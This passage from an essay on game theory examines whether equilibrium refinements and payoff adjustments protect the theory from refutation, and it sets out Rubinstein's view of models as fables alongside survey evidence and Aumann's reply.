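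The defence is weakest on the remaining condition, time. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that economists do not know enough about how fast people learn. Nine buyers reached the equilibrium price within seven auctions, while 18 drivers choosing between two roads were still switching after 200 rounds.

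## The charge that equilibrium concepts are revised to protect the theory

One way to excuse a failed prediction is to say that the players needed more practice. Some game theorists have said that others in their field also excuse failures by changing the rule that picks out an equilibrium or by changing the game.

The economist Vincent Crawford, in *Theory and experiment in the analysis of strategic interaction*, describes how economists usually apply game theory. A theorist models a situation as a game and finds its equilibria. If there are several, the theorist picks one by common sense, by a refinement, by an argument about learning or for convenience, then compares it with rough facts and intuitions about what happens. The theorist removes any mismatch, as far as possible, "by adjusting the model or proposing new selection criteria". Crawford thinks economists learned a lot this way.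 But no step in this routine could lead anyone to conclude that equilibrium predicts badly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* reports that theorists proposed so many refinements, or criteria for selecting among equilibria, that in many games with several equilibria, each equilibrium has a refinement that justifies it. Theorists then had to choose among refinements instead. Larry Samuelson, among others, hoped that evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population, would help. A later revision of the entry reports the same difficulty there, because several definitions of evolutionary stability all have some intuitive appeal. Ken Binmore complained, as Eddie Dekel quotes him in a discussion of one of Binmore's papers, that refinements yield "contradictory conclusions from hypotheses said to be 'reasonable' or 'plausible'".

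Together these criticisms make the serious charge that no experiment could count against the theory. If every equilibrium has some refinement that supports it, a theorist can wait for the result and then adopt the refinement that fits. If none fits, the theorist can rewrite the payoffs. Whether the charge is fair depends on what refinements do, which is quite different from rewriting payoffs.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

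Reinhard Selten started the search for refinements in 1965 with an example much like one in Eric van Damme (2002), *Strategic equilibrium*. In a business version of the example, a newcomer decides whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the newcomer enters, the incumbent either starts a price war or shares the market.

| | Newcomer's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
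|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer stays out** | 1 | 3 |
| **Newcomer enters, incumbent fights** | 0 | 0 |
| **Newcomer enters, incumbent shares** | 3 | 1 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the newcomer enters and the incumbent shares. In another, the incumbent plans to fight and the newcomer stays out. Neither firm would gain by changing only its own strategy in this second equilibrium. The newcomer would get 0 instead of 1 by entering, and the incumbent's plan doesn't lower its payoff because it never has to fight. But if the newcomer did enter, the incumbent would get 0 by fighting and 1 by sharing, so the newcomer is staying out because of a threat the incumbent would not want to carry out.

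Selten's remedy was subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that could be played as a game of its own. The incumbent's decision after entry is one such part, and the incumbent does best there by sharing. Theorists usually find subgame perfect equilibria by backward induction, working from the last move to the first. In this game, the incumbent would share, so the newcomer enters.

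Fudenberg and Levine's hijacking model has the same structure if all hijackers intend to release their passengers. A plan to fight back would deter them, but once hijackers strike, passengers do better by giving in. Subgame perfection leaves only the equilibrium in which hijackers strike and passengers give in. That matches the 1990s, when official policy was to comply and there were roughly 18 hijackings a year.

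The refinement assumes that players expect rational behaviour in future even from someone who has just behaved irrationally. Van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium*, cites extensive criticism of this assumption. Fudenberg and Levine add that in larger games players must correctly forecast how their opponents would coordinate in situations that none of them has ever seen.

### Mistakes, and costlier mistakes

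In 1975 Selten proposed treating irrational moves as slips. Players intend to play their equilibrium strategies, but each has a tiny chance of choosing any other action by accident. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria in games with such mistakes, as the chance of a mistake shrinks to zero.

Suppose two players each choose A, B or C, and both receive the amount in the table. Roger Myerson used these payoffs in 1978.

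| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B | Other player chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You choose A** | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| **You choose B** | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| **You choose C** | −9 | −7 | −7 |

Without C, both players choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing B, since a player who switches alone still gets 0. But if the other player chooses A by mistake one time in a thousand, choosing A earns 0.001 on average and choosing B earns nothing. This advantage shrinks as mistakes become rarer but never disappears, so trembling-hand perfection rules out the equilibrium in which both choose B.

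Adding C brings that equilibrium back. If the other player intends B but chooses A and C by mistake one time in a thousand each, A earns 0.001 − 0.009 = −0.008 and B earns −0.007, so B is now the better choice. Selten's definition requires an equilibrium to survive only one pattern of mistakes, and this pattern is enough. Yet no sensible player would choose C, because B never does worse and sometimes does much better.

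Myerson objected that people try harder to avoid mistakes that lose them more. Against someone playing B, choosing A by mistake loses nothing and choosing C loses 7. His proper equilibrium therefore requires the worse mistake to be far less likely, so that its probability divided by that of the lesser mistake shrinks to zero. If C is a hundred times rarer than A, A earns slightly more than zero and B slightly less, so both players choosing B is not a proper equilibrium. Quantal response equilibrium, by contrast, keeps mistakes in its prediction instead of letting their probability shrink to zero.

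### Beliefs after a surprise

Subgame perfection can also fail to rule out empty threats when players cannot see everything that has happened. Van Damme shows this with a version of the entry game in which the first player has two ways of entering, with the same payoffs. The second player sees that entry has occurred but not which way the first player chose. Because the second player doesn't know exactly where in the game they are, their decision no longer starts a game of its own. Subgame perfection therefore imposes no condition on that decision and again allows the empty threat to fight.

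David Kreps and Robert Wilson closed the gap in 1982 with sequential equilibrium, which specifies beliefs as well as strategies. At every point, a player assigns probabilities to the possible histories and chooses a best response given those probabilities. On the equilibrium path, the beliefs follow from the strategies. Off the path, they must be beliefs that small mistakes could have produced. In the game with two ways of entering, sharing pays the incumbent more than fighting whichever way the newcomer came in, so no belief justifies fighting and sequential equilibrium rules out the threat.

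Sequential equilibrium and trembling-hand perfection select the same equilibria in almost all games, although Kreps and Wilson themselves doubted whether they had correctly defined the link between beliefs and mistakes. Applied economists often added the further rule that a player who has ruled out some type of opponent must never reconsider. Three theorists showed in 1987 that this rule can leave a game with no equilibrium.

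Sequential equilibrium still allows strange beliefs. In an example In-Koo Cho and David Kreps published in 1987, Player 1 is strong with probability 90% and weak with probability 10%, and only Player 1 knows which. Player 1 chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. Player 2 sees the breakfast and decides whether to start a duel. A strong Player 1 prefers beer and a weak one prefers quiche. The preferred breakfast is worth 1 to Player 1, and avoiding a duel is worth 2.

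| Player 1's payoff | Beer, no duel | Beer, duel | Quiche, no duel | Quiche, duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Weak** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Player 2 gets 1 for duelling with a weak opponent or leaving a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise.

In one equilibrium, both types have beer, and Player 2 would challenge anyone who had quiche. In the other, both types have quiche, and Player 2 would challenge anyone who had beer. The quiche equilibrium requires Player 2 to believe that a beer drinker is at least 50% likely to be weak. Sequential equilibrium permits this belief, since it would be correct if weak types had beer by mistake at least nine times as often as strong ones.

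Under Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion, we check which types could gain by departing from the equilibrium. When both types have quiche, the weak type gets 3 and could get at most 2 from beer, while the strong type gets 2 and could get 3. Player 2 should therefore conclude that a beer drinker is strong and not challenge them. A strong Player 1 would then order beer, so the criterion rules out the quiche equilibrium. The beer equilibrium survives, because only a weak player could gain by ordering quiche, and Player 2 is right to challenge anyone who does.

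### Reading intentions from earlier moves

Player 2 learns about the opponent's type from the opponent's breakfast. Players can also infer what an opponent plans to do next from the opponent's past moves, which game theorists call forward induction. In a story adapted from van Damme's example, Ann can end the game at once, giving herself and Bob 2 each. Otherwise, they choose between two meeting places at the same time. Meeting at Ann's favourite gives her 3 and Bob 1, meeting at Bob's gives her 1 and him 3, and missing each other gives both nothing.

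In one equilibrium, Ann ends the game and takes a certain 2 because both players expect that they would otherwise meet at Bob's favourite. This equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect, since if Ann carries on, Bob can treat her move as a slip with no bearing on her next choice. Van Damme finds it much more convincing that Ann carried on deliberately. She gave up 2 and could earn at most 1 by going to Bob's favourite, so she must be planning to go to her own. Bob should therefore go there too. Expecting this, Ann carries on and earns 3.

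Strategic stability, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed in 1986, was partly an attempt to capture such reasoning. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium has to survive only one pattern of small mistakes, but Kohlberg and Mertens wanted the prediction to survive every pattern. Often no single equilibrium can do this, so they selected a smallest possible closed set of equilibria such that, whatever small mistakes are added to the game, the resulting game has an equilibrium close to the set. Their first definition was inconsistent with backward induction in some games, and Mertens later repaired it. In the example with Ann and Bob, stability rules out the outcome in which Ann ends the game.

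### Refinements that disagree

Binmore was right that these ideas conflict. In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten published a theory of equilibrium selection under which people should play the same subgame in the same way however they reached it. Suppose chance decides whether Ann or Bob gets the option of ending the game with 2 each. In the only stable outcome, whoever gets the option turns it down and earns 3. The meeting place then depends on who had the option, so no prediction can satisfy both stability and Harsanyi and Selten's principle. Van Damme also describes a game in which the first player leaves at once under backward induction, with payoffs of 2 and 0, but stays under a forward-induction argument, and each player gets 2.

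Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, show that a choice that looks technical can matter a lot. They discuss procedures that repeatedly delete weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Their example lists Row's payoff first in each cell.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
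| **C** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A weakly dominates both C and D. If a theorist deletes both at once, X is always best for Column, and Row's best response to X is A, so the prediction is A and X. If the theorist deletes only D first, Column still has a reason to play Y, in case Row plays C. The theorist then deletes Z, followed by B, which leaves four possible outcomes instead of one. Hillas and Kohlberg find such procedures plausible on the surface but poorly motivated, because they rest on a hidden assumption that the strategies deleted late are much more likely than those deleted early.

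Even a single principle can have odd implications. Suppose Ann has no option to end the game, but before choosing a meeting place she can publicly burn one unit of her own payoff. If she burns it and goes to Bob's favourite, she gets at most 0, which is worse than she could do without burning anything. Bob should therefore expect her to go to her own favourite after burning, which earns her 3 − 1 = 2. If she burns nothing and goes to Bob's favourite, she gets at most 1, less than the 2 from burning. So Bob should also expect her at her own favourite when she burns nothing, and she earns 3. Ann gets her preferred outcome merely because she could have burned something. But then a rational Ann would never burn anything, and it is unclear why Bob should infer a rational plan if she did. Van Damme, who sets out the argument, concludes that it "is not intuitive at all".

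### Where the charge fails and where it holds

Every refinement here only discards Nash equilibria, so none can account for behaviour that was not a Nash equilibrium to begin with. In one of Goeree and Holt's games, the only equilibrium has Row choosing Top half the time, but 96% of Row players chose it. No refinement can explain that result. Nor can one explain the cooperation in the RAND experiment if the payoffs were as Dresher and Flood wrote them, since in equilibrium both players would always defect.

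Refinements make the theory easier to refute. In the ultimatum game, it is a Nash equilibrium for the first player to offer $5 and for the second to plan to reject anything less. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium because a player who cares only about money would not turn down $4. Offers of $5 are therefore consistent with Nash equilibrium alone and count as evidence against the theory only when subgame perfection is added.

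This benefit depends on choosing the refinement before seeing the data. A theorist who drops subgame perfection after seeing newcomers stay out of markets, or adopts it after seeing them enter, has made no prediction about entry. Crawford's routine makes this mistake easy. But choosing late lets the theorist explain only outcomes that Nash equilibrium already allowed. The theorist cannot use any refinement to explain a newcomer who enters knowing that a price war is certain, since that newcomer could have earned 1 by staying out.

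Theorists mostly developed the refinements around invented games in which some equilibrium seemed unreasonable, so this history does not look like a rescue from bad data either. Van Damme describes the aim as finding which agreements rational players would keep to, and leaves aside how people might reach one. He concedes that learning and evolution may matter more than reasoning in economic life. Crawford criticises theorists for getting most of their information about behaviour from introspection and casual observation. On that account, the refinements had too little contact with evidence, and untested refinements had no predictive record for theorists to protect.

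Dekel replies to Binmore that intuition is unavoidable, since every theory starts from assumptions it doesn't derive. He sees no reason to discard what economists have learned about empty threats just because nobody has fully justified backward induction. But he also holds economists as responsible for their choice of solution concept as for their other assumptions, and rejects the view that they may adopt whichever one is useful. His reply answers the complaint that refinements began as intuitions, but it doesn't support choosing a refinement after seeing the result.

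Theorists can account for much more behaviour by changing the game than by refining its equilibria. If the incumbent fights after entry, no refinement of the original game permits this, but a theorist can add that the incumbent enjoys punishing rivals and raise its payoff from fighting from 0 to 2. Fighting is then its best response. Without limits, this method can turn any behaviour into an equilibrium, because the theorist can give each player 1 for doing whatever they did and 0 for anything else. Such an assumption has content only if it also predicts behaviour that the theorist did not use to choose it.

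McCubbins, Turner and Weller make this charge against these additions in *The Mythology of Game Theory*. They argue that researchers add psychological axioms whenever behaviour departs from equilibrium, to protect a core assumption that players share the same expectations about one another. They tested whether 180 people behaved consistently across games. In one game, a first player could send some of $5 to a second player, who received triple the amount and could return any of it. In another, the same people again chose how much to give as the second player, with the same sums but no earlier gift. Subgame perfection predicts zero transfers throughout if people care only about money. Of the 62 who returned money in the first game, only 40 gave any in the second. Across four decisions in three games, 41% of participants either always matched the prediction or always departed from it.

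These results count against explaining the transfers by one fixed taste, such as generosity, but they don't rule out added preferences in general. The 22 people who returned money after a gift and gave nothing without one behaved as people who like to repay favours would. But a theorist who adds generosity for some people and gratitude for others has more ways to fit the data, and so needs more independent evidence for those preferences.

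### When almost anything is an equilibrium

A theorist can also make more outcomes count as equilibria without adding anything to the theory, by studying a game that people play repeatedly. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, the equilibria include steady cooperation, steady defection, and a lopsided cycle in which both cooperate for two rounds and Row alone defects in the third. The cycle repeats unless someone departs from it, after which both defect in every round. Over a full cycle, Row averages 2.33 per round and Column 1.33.

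Column is most tempted in the second round, just before Row's turn to defect. Defecting there gains Column 1. If Column keeps to the arrangement instead, later rounds pay 0, 2, 2 and so on, compared with 1 each time under mutual defection. The differences are −1, +1 and +1, repeating. Weighting each by the chance that the game lasts that long gives

(−0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³) / (1 − 0.9³) = 0.639 / 0.271 ≈ 2.36.

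Column would lose 2.36 to gain 1, so keeping to the arrangement is a best response. The same holds in the other rounds, and Row has even more to lose. The threat is credible because permanent mutual defection is itself an equilibrium, so the arrangement is also subgame perfect.

This is an instance of the folk theorem. Roughly, if players care enough about future payoffs, any average payoffs they can jointly produce are possible in equilibrium, so long as each player gets more than they could guarantee alone. The theory still rules out averages below 1, because either player can guarantee 1 per round by defecting. But it permits full cooperation, no cooperation and many levels in between, so observing any one of these is weak evidence for the theory.

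Games with a known last round can have the same problem if their one-shot version has several equilibria. Forward induction can rule out some of the resulting equilibria. Suppose Ann and Bob play the meeting game twice, without Ann's earlier options, and are due to meet at her favourite both times, which would earn Bob 2 in all. If he instead goes to his own favourite in the first round, he gets nothing in that round. That makes sense only if he plans to go there again, because any other plan would earn him at most 1 in all. Ann should therefore meet him there in the second round, which earns him 3 and makes the original arrangement unstable.

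### Who decides what the players can do

A modeller has to list the players' strategies before looking for equilibria. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005) in *What's wrong with game theory*, thinks this is the theory's basic weakness. Chess, poker and auctions have rules that state what each player may do and when. Most economic life has no such rules, so the modeller chooses the strategies, and a different choice can produce a different equilibrium. Quiggin accepts that game theory can offer insight, but in most cases he does not expect definite and reliable predictions from it. He sees the same problem in the folk theorem, because the set of strategies becomes enormous in an endlessly repeated game.

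The standard textbook example is competition between two firms that sell identical goods. Suppose each unit costs 30 to make and the market price is 120 minus the total quantity sold. If the firms choose quantities, each produces 30 units in equilibrium and the price is 60. If they choose prices, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price reaches 30. The costs and customers are the same in both cases, but each firm earns a profit of 900 in the first and nothing in the second.

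A modeller who sees a price of 60 and then decides that the firms must be choosing quantities has not explained the price. Sometimes there is independent evidence that firms choose quantities, for example if they must build factories long before they sell anything. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the rules and tells the participants what they are, so Quiggin's objection is much weaker against experiments than against claims about whole industries.

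### Slight doubts about payoffs

Refinements assume that the game on paper is exactly the game people are playing. In the entry game, suppose there is a 1% chance that a price war would attract so many new customers that each firm would earn 2. Only the newcomer knows whether this is so. There is now an equilibrium in which the newcomer enters only when a price war would be profitable. The incumbent therefore infers from entry that a war would be profitable and fights, expecting 2 instead of 1. In the other 99% of cases the newcomer stays out, because entering would start a war that earns it nothing. This restores the equilibrium that subgame perfection ruled out, even if the chance is only one in a million.

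Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine proved in 1988 that slight uncertainty can justify every Nash equilibrium in which no player randomizes in this way. But their result requires that a player may know more about another player's payoffs than that other player does. If the newcomer and the incumbent each had private information only about their own payoffs, an ordinary incumbent would still share after entry, and the empty threat would still fail. If a player moves more than once, private information about one's own payoffs can be enough, because a surprising first move changes what others expect that player to do next.

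Van Damme questions whether these doubts are slight, since a possibility that hardly matters at the start can determine what players believe once something unexpected happens. He concludes that theorists cannot tell which equilibria would hold without knowing what the model leaves out. Other kinds of uncertainty make the prediction more definite. He and Hans Carlsson found that in games with two players and two actions each, small errors in both players' observations of the payoffs force them towards one particular equilibrium.

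Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved a broader result in 2007. Each player has beliefs about the payoffs, beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on. If players can be uncertain about a wide enough range of payoffs, then for any rationalizable strategy, some small change in these beliefs makes it the only rationalizable one. A theorist who knows the beliefs only approximately therefore cannot use any refinement to rule out a rationalizable strategy with confidence. In the stag hunt and the 9-1 game, every strategy is rationalizable, so none can be ruled out this way. However, their definition of a small change allows beliefs to differ completely at very high levels, such as the hundredth, and it is doubtful that real people have beliefs that deep.

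Some predictions do survive slight doubt about payoffs. Dekel and Fudenberg showed in 1990 that one form of such doubt justifies deleting weakly dominated strategies once, then repeatedly deleting strictly dominated ones, which always do worse than some alternative, until none remain. Hillas and Kohlberg consider this procedure the one well-motivated way to strengthen rationalizability. In the entry game, it removes the plan to fight and then the newcomer's option of staying out, which leaves Selten's prediction. It removes no strategies in the stag hunt or the 9-1 game.

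## Rubinstein's argument that game theory adds little to intuition

Ariel Rubinstein, an economist at Tel Aviv University and New York University, believes that game theory yields neither forecasts nor useful advice, and that theorists should stop implying that it does. He thinks that people who accuse theorists of shielding the theory from bad results are wrong to assume that its purpose is to predict behaviour. Rubinstein is himself a game theorist whose 1982 model of bargaining bears his name, and he wrote a leading textbook on the subject with Martin Osborne.

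Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, described game theory as an abstract inquiry into the concepts people use when they reason about conflict. He started with "strategy", which theorists usually define as a plan of action, although it contains more than a plan would. In the earlier game, Ann can end play at once and collect 2. If she means to do that, she needs no plan for choosing a meeting place afterwards, but her strategy has to include one because otherwise nobody can work out whether ending the game was her best choice. Rubinstein interpreted an equilibrium strategy as a description of both what a player intends to do and the considerations that make it optimal.

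He also argued that a good model describes a situation as the players perceive it, even if the physical rules are different. Suppose the two players in the hundred-round game at RAND didn't think about the last round until it was close. A theorist could then model their game as one with no known last round, in which steady cooperation can be an equilibrium. That model may be closer to how they thought. But choosing the players' perceptions after seeing what they did has the same flaw as choosing their payoffs that way, so the approach suits a theorist who no longer aims to predict play.

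### Models as fables

By the time of his presidential address to the Econometric Society, Rubinstein was comparing models to fables. A fable leaves out distracting details so that one theme stands out, and anyone can dismiss it as unrealistic. In *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist*, Rubinstein (2006) wrote that economic models work the same way and "are not meant to be testable".

Rubinstein argues against using game theory in practice because a model omits most of what is true of a real case, and the omitted details often decide how the case turns out. A result that holds in the model is therefore neither a forecast of the case nor advice about it. If a game theorist does give good advice, in his view, it comes from intelligence or experience that the theory didn't supply. When people asked him to help negotiate the purchase of an apartment, or to join a team planning political negotiations,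 he told them that his professional knowledge was of no use.

In a 2013 essay in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Rubinstein applied the argument to the euro crisis. Commentators had likened the crisis to the prisoner's dilemma and to chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Rubinstein saw similarities, but thought the comparison no deeper than likening the crisis to a Greek tragedy. People recognise the tragedy as a figure of speech, he argued, yet for some reason accept the game as science. An article printed beside his essay supplied an example. A *Wall Street Journal* writer, discussing work by Bank of America analysts, had described the "Nash equilibrium" of the euro zone as one in which Italy refuses to reform and Germany refuses to pay to keep it in. Italy kept the euro. Deriving that equilibrium requires first deciding what each country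 stood to gain or lose, and calling the result a "Nash equilibrium" does not help with that.

Rubinstein also has some evidence that formal models make people overlook things. In 2004 he asked Israeli students to imagine being vice president of a pest-control company during a recession, and to recommend how many of its 196 non-permanent workers to keep. Keeping 100 would bring the highest annual profit, 2 million shekels, while keeping all 196 would still bring 0.4 million. Some students saw the profits in a table, while others saw a formula that gave similar figures, 2√*x* − 0.1*x* − 8 for *x* workers. Only 16% of the mathematics students who saw the table chose 100, but about 75% of students in every group that received the formula maximised profit. The formula may have looked like an exam question. Many students who chose 100 believed that a real vice president would dismiss fewer people,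 so they hadn't forgotten what the formula left out.

Rubinstein's argument is weakest where it infers that game theory can't forecast because it leaves out details. Every theory omits details, and some predict well because those details don't matter. The equilibrium prediction for Levine and Palfrey's laboratory elections ignored everything about the voters except their party and their cost of voting, yet it matched the results well. Rubinstein could answer that the experimenters designed the elections to fit the model. That is a fair point about laboratories, but it supports only the more modest claim that we seldom know whether a real situation is close enough to the model. Rubinstein goes further. When Sophie Roell asked him, in *The best books on Game Theory*, whether game theory had ever pleasantly surprised him by what it could deliver, he said that it "categorically" could not.

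### The comparison with logic

Rubinstein often compares game theory to logic. Logic is a serious subject, but he doubts that a logician could help a judge find out who is telling the truth, and he would not replace judges with philosophers. He would not appoint a game theorist as a strategic adviser either.

Rubinstein finds game theory interesting and has spent much of his life on it. He thinks good models influence how people think, and so affect the world through culture. He allows that abstract work may turn out to be useful, as logic did in the development of computer science, though he does not think universities should have to justify research in the humanities and social sciences by its usefulness. He accepts that people's behaviour in games follows patterns, but thinks researchers can find them by looking at data, with little or no help from the theory. He told Roell that his views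 were "extreme compared to many of my colleagues".

Rubinstein is angry at how the field advertises itself. He complains that nearly every book on game theory opens with a list of everything the theory is relevant to. In *Economic Fables* (2012), he recalls a lecture in Bangkok in February 2006, during a political crisis, in which he told the audience that game theory was not relevant to practical questions. A Thai newspaper reported the lecture the next day under the headline "Time to go to the polls, game theory says". The economist Hal Varian wrote in the *New York Times* in 2002 that Nash had discovered how to predict the outcome of virtually any strategic interaction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Game Theory* describes the theory as the most important and useful tool for analysing interdependent choices. Rubinstein doubts that game theory deserves the credit even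 for its most famous success, the American spectrum auctions of 1994, and instead credits the designers' intuition and simulations with people.

He made a similar case in an afterword to the sixtieth-anniversary edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that set the field's agenda. In EconTalk's *Ariel Rubinstein on Game Theory and Behavioral Economics*, he discussed the afterword and argued that game theorists have a natural incentive to exaggerate. A related motto on his home page says that economists think everyone responds to incentives except economists. An incentive to exaggerate is a reason to check theorists' claims, but it does not show that they are false.

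### Victims of game theory

In *Economic Fables*, Rubinstein calls people "Victims of Game Theory" if they choose an equilibrium action when common sense would have earned them more. His evidence comes from a website where students and people who attended his lectures imagined playing various games.

About 12,300 of Rubinstein's respondents said how they would divide $100 in the ultimatum game. Nearly half offered $50. Another 12% offered $1, in line with subgame perfect equilibrium if people care only about money. Rubinstein estimates that at least three responders in four would reject $1, so a proposer who offered it would average less than $25, against nearly $50 for an equal split. He found that equilibrium play also did worse in the traveller's dilemma, in which two people each name a price and the one who names the lower price wins a small bonus. The equilibrium choice could earn $185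 at most, while a far higher price would have averaged $262 against his respondents.

These figures show that equilibrium is bad advice against people who do not play it, but they do not vindicate common sense. Of the 8,100 people who considered an offer of $10, 63% said they would accept. A proposer who offered $10 would average 0.63 × $90 = $56.70, more than an equal split brings. Some of these people might have refused a real offer, but Rubinstein had expected nearly everyone to refuse, as he would himself. Refusals were more common than the theory predicts but less common than he expected.

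Game theory as a whole also does not recommend offering $1 to someone who will probably refuse, since that is not a best response. The "victims" wrongly assumed that their opponents would play the equilibrium too.

Rubinstein also suspected that learning game theory makes people selfish and devious. In 1998 he and a group of students gave a questionnaire to people about to take a game theory course and to others who had finished one. He reports that they found no effect, but says he still believes it exists.

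### Hide-and-seek

Hide-and-seek is a cleaner test because fairness is not a factor. Rubinstein first studied the game with Amos Tversky and Dana Heller. In a later survey, he randomly assigned 3,500 students to hide a treasure in one of four boxes or to look for it. The boxes were in a row, marked A, B, A and A, and a seeker could open only one.

In equilibrium, both players choose each box a quarter of the time, though the students did not. If the hider favoured one box, the seeker would open it, and if the seeker neglected one, the hider would use it. The seeker should therefore succeed 25% of the time.

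| | First box (A) | Second box (B) | Third box (A) | Fourth box (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium, both roles** | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| **Hiders** | 17% | 25% | 35% | 23% |
| **Seekers** | 11% | 27% | 47% | 15% |

Both groups favoured the third box, perhaps because it avoids the ends and the odd letter. The chance that a randomly chosen seeker beats a randomly chosen hider is

(0.17 × 0.11) + (0.25 × 0.27) + (0.35 × 0.47) + (0.23 × 0.15) ≈ 0.285.

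The experiment supports Rubinstein's warning for seekers. A seeker who followed the theory and chose at random would find the treasure only 25% of the time, which is worse than the average seeker and much worse than the 35% from always opening the third box. But the experiment contradicts his warning for hiders. A hider who followed the theory would lose the treasure 25% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the average hider. Always using the first box would be better still, since only 11% of seekers looked there.

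He adds that such findings stop being reliable once people hear about them. In *Economic Fables* he imagines advising the US Army in 2003, when Saddam Hussein might be hiding in any of four palaces along a river and the army could bomb only one. If nobody in Baghdad had read the study, he would attack the third palace. If Saddam's advisers had read it and thought the Americans had not, they would send Saddam to one of the end palaces, so Rubinstein would attack an end palace. If both sides had read it and everyone knew this, he would not know what to advise.

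Game theory does have advice for that last case, which is to attack each palace with a probability of one quarter. This gives a 25% chance of success whatever Saddam's advisers have read, and no other rule guarantees as much. Rubinstein explains this kind of guarantee elsewhere in the chapter and calls the theorem behind it "game theory at its best".

Most people might think of choosing at random without any theory. But suppose a hit on the third palace is worth two points to the attacker and costs the hider two, while a hit elsewhere is worth one. The attacker gets the best guarantee by attacking the third palace less often than the others, with a probability of 1/7 against 2/7 for each of them, although intuition suggests attacking it more often. The attacker then averages 2/7 of a point, about 0.29, wherever the target hides, while equal probabilities guarantee only 0.25. Real players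 probably would not choose this way, given that nearly all the Row players in Goeree and Holt's experiment chose the option with the raised prize. But the calculation gives an attacker who fears being outguessed a better guarantee than intuition would.

### Redundant or wrong

Rubinstein gives examples of predictions from game theory that add nothing to intuition, and of others that contradict intuition and are wrong. These are different criticisms, and they cannot both apply to the same prediction.

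In one of his survey games, two coffee-shop chains each choose one of seven identical apartment blocks in a row, and residents go to the nearest shop. The only equilibrium is for both to choose the middle block. About 68% of 8,100 people chose it, and presumably few needed game theory to do so. In the ultimatum game, the standard prediction is wrong, and common sense is enough to see that offering $1 is unwise.

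With three chains, the coffee-shop game falls between these cases. If all three were in the middle, each would get a third of the seven blocks, but one that moved a block to the side would get three blocks. In the equilibrium where all three use the same mixed strategy, each picks the middle block 20% of the time and each adjacent block 40% of the time. Among 7,400 respondents, 43% picked the middle. The theory correctly predicted that the middle would become less popular, but the predicted share was less than half the observed one. People who chose the middle also answered faster than those who chose the blocks between it and the ends, with a median of 54 seconds against 80, which fits Rubinstein's view that the middle is an instinctive choice.

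A theory that contradicts intuition and turns out to be wrong has made a testable claim. This seems awkward for Rubinstein, who holds that models are fables, since no survey can refute a fable. He can reply that his data count only against people who use models to forecast or advise. That reply is consistent, but it concedes a lot. *Game Theory – A Severe Case of 'as if' Model Platonism* (2018), a commentary from the World Economics Association, describes the refusal to relate models to the real world as "pure defeatism" and asks why anyone should spend time on models that tell us nothing about it. Rubinstein would say that they tell us something about how we think. But whether people think that way is also an empirical question, and his own surveys suggest that many don't.

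### Organising what we know

Robert Aumann agrees with Rubinstein that prediction is not the main purpose of game theory, but draws a very different conclusion. In his 1985 essay *What Is Game Theory Trying to Accomplish?*, he argued that science aims at comprehension, which means fitting many observations together in a simple and unified way. He would therefore judge a solution concept more by the relationships it reveals than by how plausible its assumptions look. Nash equilibrium does well by this standard, because one definition applies to auctions, elections and traffic. But Aumann also regarded predictions as an excellent test of comprehension. On his account, a concept that organises many subjects but predicts badly in most of them has organised them badly, so evidence can count against the theory in a way that it cannot count against Rubinstein's fables.

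In *An Interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart, 2005), Aumann gives an example of useful strategic thinking. Around 1960, many Americans wanted to build nuclear fallout shelters. Game theorists pointed out that the Soviet Union could see this as aggressive, because a country with shelters has less to fear from retaliation and so more reason to strike first. Many people would have missed this, but the argument only requires looking at one's actions from the other side's point of view, without any equilibrium concept or mathematics. Rubinstein would probably count it as good sense, and he accepts that studying game theory can draw attention to strategic considerations people had missed.

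Formal work more plausibly adds to intuition when it shows that several reasonable intuitions cannot all be right. *Game Theory Too Much and Too Little*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, points out that we can read the stranger results of backward induction either as achievements of the theory or as evidence that its assumptions about people are implausible.

Rubinstein's presidential address contains an example, although it concerns one person's choices and not a game. Adam, in the Garden of Eden, can eat up to two apples a day and is impatient. He would give up two apples tomorrow to have one today instead of none, and one apple tomorrow to have two today instead of one. Suppose he is due one apple tomorrow and one the day after. He would rather have both tomorrow, and he would rather have one today than two tomorrow. So he prefers one apple today to one a day for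 two days starting tomorrow. By the same argument, he prefers one apple today to one a day for four days starting the day after tomorrow, and each further day of delay doubles the number of days. With a delay of 17 days, the number reaches 131,072, which is more than 120 years. So Adam would give up an apple a day for life, starting on day 18, to have a single apple today.

Each assumption about Adam's impatience sounds reasonable, and hardly anyone would notice the problem without working through the steps, so working through them adds to intuition. Rubinstein draws a different lesson. He doubts that any set of assumptions avoids absurd conclusions when applied far from the setting it was made for, so he does not think an absurd result is always a reason to abandon a model.

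### A governess and seventeen demands

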